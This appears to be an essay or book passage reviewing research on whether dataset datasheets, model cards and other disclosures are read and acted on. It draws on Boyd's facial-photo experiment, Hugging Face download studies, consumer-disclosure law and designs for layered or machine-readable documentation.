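The most direct test of datasheets comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Karen Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning, with an average of 3.5 years' experience. Each had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use an unfamiliar set of face photographs for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to find faces in security footage, recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious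 behaviour.

Boyd chose 171 photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, but told participants that the set was a random sample of a larger dataset. Eleven participants, assigned at random, also received a datasheet disclosing that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. The datasheet did not mention the dangers of the jewellery project itself, such as false accusations of theft.

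Participants thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. This order let Boyd distinguish participants who raised a problem on their own from those who raised one only when asked.

| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
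|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants given the datasheet read at least part of it. The one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an ethical problem. Without prompting, seven of the 11 (64%) noticed a problem, compared with 33% of the participants without the datasheet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still put its group at least this far ahead about 15% of the time. Also, only four of the seven had the datasheet on their screens when they first raised a problem.

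Participants probably opened the datasheet more often than they would in ordinary work, because Boyd was watching, they received $40 for the session, and they had little else to open. Even so, three of them commented on its length and closed it, returning only when they had a question about the data. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

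The experiment gives some hints about which passages prompt readers to raise ethical problems. The datasheet prompted six such remarks, half of them while the participant was reading technical material, such as how the images were selected. One participant said "don't care" while going through the answers on restrictions and confidentiality, then read that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Stating that no analysis was done is one of the easiest answers for a creator to write.

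A participant could know about bias in general and still misjudge these photographs. One participant without a datasheet almost immediately mentioned a well-known project on bias in facial recognition, but then judged the photographs "almost uniformly distributed".

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

While working, participants offered too few decisions for Boyd to compare the two groups. In the interviews they had plenty of ideas, many of them incompatible. Some wanted the photographs to match the demographics of the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the population of the United States, and others wanted each demographic group to be the same size. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too.

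Nine participants raised the privacy or consent of the people in the photographs, but only two proposed any remedy for privacy problems. The best sign that datasheets influence choices is that all four participants who considered looking for a different dataset had a datasheet. But they did not have to find another dataset, pay for it or explain the delay to a client, and the session ended before anyone trained a model. The experiment therefore measured whether participants opened the datasheet and noticed problems, along with some of their intentions, but not their actual choices or any harm.

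In a company, the person who notices a problem may have no power to fix it. One participant said it was important to be able to "raise your voice without losing your job". In interviews for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), a data scientist said the team did not really think about whether to take in a dataset: "If it is available to us, we ingest it." Withdrawing a dataset is the strongest warning its creators can give, but researchers kept using DukeMTMC after its creators withdrew it.

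### Repeating a number and using it

Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, tested whether analysts understood documentation about errors in data. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes how often people in each country view each page. To protect readers' privacy, one version of the data rounds each count up to the next 100, and the other adds random noise that moves the count up or down by less than 36 views 95% of the time.

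The team wrote documentation for both versions, revised it after comments from five experts, and asked 15 people experienced in data analysis to read it and complete some tasks. Fourteen gave the correct range for a single day's count, using the margin stated in the documentation. Only three reasoned correctly about the average of ten days. Random errors partly cancel out, so the noisy version's margin shrinks by a factor of √10, from about 36 views to 11. Rounding up makes every count too high by up to 100, so averaging does not narrow the range. Several participants thought the errors would accumulate and make the average less certain than a single count.

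The study was not about bias, and it cannot show whether people read documentation without being told to, because the researchers told participants to read it. But readers could easily have the same difficulty with a bias statement. A reader could repeat that the annotators called 15% of harmless Swahili comments abusive without working out that more than half of the Swahili "abusive" labels might be wrong. Dataset creators can do such calculations in advance for the most likely uses. Triedman and colleagues recommend software that calculates the uncertainty as the analyst works.

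Some participants used the documentation to judge whether the data suited a purpose. One decided the rounded counts were useless for studying rarely viewed pages, where the difference between one view and 50 matters. Others wrongly concluded that the version with more accurate counts must protect privacy less.

### What downloads can show

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 42 popular Hugging Face models whose pages had no documentation or at most 100 words. A team member employed by Hugging Face wrote a model card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and over the same period for 92 similar models whose pages it left unchanged.

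The results differed between the two batches of cards. For 16 models whose cards were posted in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% range 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. For 26 models whose cards were posted a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this is unconvincing because the holiday fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both batches. The sample was small, so a few models that happened to become popular could have produced much of the rise.

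A larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared popular and unpopular pages without changing them, using 66,909 Hugging Face models collected in February 2026. The median model card had 451 words among the most downloaded tenth of models and 234 among the least downloaded 80%. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. Of 18 popular cards the team read, 12 included something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

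The team did not check unpopular cards in the same way, so the 12 cannot show that discussing limitations is associated with popularity. The 18 cards were also unusually long, with a median of over 1,000 words. Wu and colleagues state that their results are not causal. A well-known laboratory may attract users by its reputation and also have staff to write long cards, or developers may improve a card because many people already use the model.

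Both studies concern models, and neither shows that anyone read a card. Hugging Face's download count includes automatic requests from programs, which can fetch a model many times without anyone visiting its page. More downloads also don't necessarily mean that a bias disclosure worked. If the creators of the Kenyan comments warned companies not to use the labels for automatic deletion, and companies listened, downloads might fall. The only comparable figure for dataset cards, from Yang and colleagues, is based on a model's predictions rather than actual changes to pages.

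### How people choose datasets

Few researchers have studied how people choose datasets, and fewer still have looked at bias statements. In *Everything you always wanted to know about a dataset*, Koesten, Simperl and colleagues (2018) analysed 269 diary entries by 69 students about how they searched for data. They also asked 80 other people to write summaries of 25 datasets. The summaries covered format, subject, places and dates, data quality and possible uses. Some comments on quality mentioned uncertainty, so people do care about some faults, but neither the diaries nor the summaries record why people rejected a dataset.

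Koesten and colleagues noted in 2018 that very few studies had tested documentation standards on users, and that still seems to be true. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure understanding, popularity or people's opinions of a new display. Published logs of how many dataset users open a section on bias are hard to find, although hosting sites could easily collect them. A site could also show the bias statement at the top of a random half of its dataset pages and see whether users picked different datasets for the same task.

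### Lessons from consumer disclosure

Legal scholars have debated similar questions for much longer, because many laws require lenders, shops and doctors to give people information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that these laws usually fail because most people do not read the disclosures, many who read them do not understand them, and each new disclosure competes with the others for attention.

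Records of online behaviour support the claim about reading. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. In ordinary work, people probably open dataset disclosures at a rate between that figure and the ten in 11 in Boyd's experiment, a very wide range.

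Disclosure may work even when few people read it, because it can change what sellers do. Richard Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes between helping people choose among existing products and giving sellers a reason to improve them. Similarly, dataset creators who expect to publish their labels' error rates might correct the labels first.

The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness is weaker than it long seemed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure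 through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell by similar amounts in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The effect of a datasheet on harm will be much harder to establish than the effect of a letter grade on illness.

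Consumers may miss a bias even when they can see the data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) describes experiments in which participants looked at faces used to train software that recognises emotions. In some versions, every unhappy face belonged to a Black person. According to Penn State's Bellisario College of Communications, most participants noticed no bias, although Black participants were more likely to see it. Participants judged the software mainly by its mistakes. A public disclosure about the Kenyan comments would therefore be more useful to commenters if it gave the share of harmless comments that the finished software deletes.

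### How expert readers differ

Developers have some of the same reasons as consumers not to read disclosures. They are busy, the documents are long, and there may be no better dataset to switch to. Reading every datasheet also becomes impractical when a model is trained on many datasets. At ten minutes each, 1,000 datasheets would take one person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

An hour spent reading disclosures can do far more good in a company than in a shop. A shopper who studies a licence agreement mainly protects themselves, while one engineer in Mombasa who understood the Swahili gap could prevent tens of thousands of wrongful deletions a month. Experts can also make reading part of other people's jobs. One of the Wikipedia analysts, who reviews research papers, rejects those that ignore page redirects, because redirects can change view counts by up to 25%. This gives researchers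 a strong reason to learn about the problem, even if they would never have read the documentation out of curiosity.

Auditors and regulators have similar power. They need to read only a sample of disclosures, as long as companies expect consequences for a bad answer and do not know which disclosures will be read. Unlike a team trying to launch a product, they are also paid to look for faults.

However, an expert buyer may understand a disclosure better than a consumer would and still have less reason to act on it. A consumer who ignores a warning usually suffers the consequences personally. If the company ignores the warning about Swahili, its users lose their comments, while the company saves the cost of new labels. The comparison with consumers is more useful for predicting who will open a document than for predicting what a reader with a legal duty or a reputation at stake will do.

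### Designs for readers

Designers can make a disclosure more likely to be read and understood, but they have to decide who it is for. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should start with the decision each kind of reader has to make, because investors, governments and researchers need different facts. Both writers have ties to the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on corporate disclosure, but their advice makes sense for datasets too. The company in Mombasa needs to know whether it can delete comments automatically, while an academic may want the annotators' full instructions.

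A short label suits readers who would not read a long datasheet, but it can reassure them too much. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its annotators were associated with greater trust and higher expectations of fairness. A label reading "diverse annotators" could have this effect even if the annotations were badly biased. A label that gives error rates, such as "Wrongly marks 15% of harmless Swahili comments as abusive, and 5% of English ones", is almost as short and much harder to misread as praise.

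Layered cards put a summary first and the details behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that shows the results of tests on AI models in two views. The default view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, replaces technical fields with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can switch to a view with the full methods. People interviewed about the system liked it, and one said it saved a huge amount of time, but their approval does not show that they would make better decisions.

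There is some evidence that presentation affects understanding. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which interactive model cards helped people understand how a model behaves. *VERA* (2026), a system for assessing language models against the EU's AI Act, includes a good design for testing such claims. Participants answer factual questions using either a dashboard or the raw result files. Because the files contain every answer, any difference in correct answers should come from the presentation. The same test could compare the two versions of a dataset card.

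A warning at the point of download reaches people who would never read a section on bias. It misses anyone who gets the file from a colleague or through a program, and people soon learn to click through a warning that appears every time. A question may hold their attention better. In Boyd's experiment, all 12 participants without a datasheet raised a problem by the end of the interview, so they knew enough to notice one and needed only a prompt. But Boyd suspects that people asked the same question at every meeting would eventually say no out of habit, and suggests asking at irregular intervals. A site could ask people who download the Kenyan comments, "Will a Swahili speaker review flagged comments before you delete them?", and show the warning only to those who answer no.

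Software can check machine-readable fields even if nobody reads the disclosure. A program could compare a company's plan for using a dataset with the dataset's documented languages, dates and error rates, and stop if they conflict. At present, the fields it would need are often missing. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards, which describe a whole AI product, are PDFs or web pages, and that very few have structured fields that software can use.

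Engineers can rewrite some of the prose by hand as requirements, which are precise statements of what a system must do. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined more than 1,200 sentences in ten model cards and ten datasheets and found many that engineers could rewrite this way. For example, "The labels are unfit for deleting Swahili comments automatically" could become "The system must send every flagged Swahili comment to a reviewer." The researchers deliberately looked for high-quality documents, so typical ones would probably yield fewer requirements.

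*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes writing such rules in a form that AI agents have to follow while they work, because existing documentation describes a system but doesn't constrain what it does. The company would still have to adopt the rule, and could remove it when a deadline approached. If the software recorded each time someone overrode a rule, an auditor could at least find out that the company knew about the problem.

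AI agents could also read disclosures. An agent could open 1,000 datasheets, which would largely solve the problem of disclosures going unopened. It would still have to recognize that a sentence about slang matters to a plan for automatic deletion, and to treat an empty bias field as missing information rather than evidence that the dataset is unbiased. The person in charge would also have to let it interrupt the work. Researchers could test much of this cheaply by giving hundreds of agents the same task, half with a disclosure and half without, and comparing how many in each group changed the plan.

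### If nobody reads the result

Supporters of datasheets can also reply that writing a disclosure early enough may improve the dataset itself, for example by prompting the creators to hire annotators from the coast. That could reduce harm even if users never read the disclosure, so neither page logs nor Boyd's experiment can be evidence against this benefit.

The argument is plausible, but it holds only if creators think about their answers. *Data Cards* (2022), an account of how Google developed its documentation format, describes teams that copied answers from an existing card. Copying made the form easier to complete but produced identical, inaccurate answers and spread the original card's errors. Disclosures written by software could have the same weakness, because creators who merely approve a draft may never consider the questions themselves.

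At first, Google assigned two reviewers to each new card, so every new card had at least two readers. The reviewers had never worked with the dataset but usually knew its subject or were skilled with data. If reviewers like these see a draft before annotation starts, they can still ask for annotators from Mombasa, but someone reading the published card can only decide whether to use the labels.

An experiment could measure whether writing disclosures improves datasets. Researchers could recruit teams that are about to build datasets, randomly assign half to answer the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, and then have outsiders check every team's labels for differences between groups. If the teams that answered the questions first had smaller differences, requiring disclosures would be worthwhile even if very few people read them. The hundreds of thousands of datasets that already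 exist would not benefit. Their users can be protected only by what they read or by checks that other people make.
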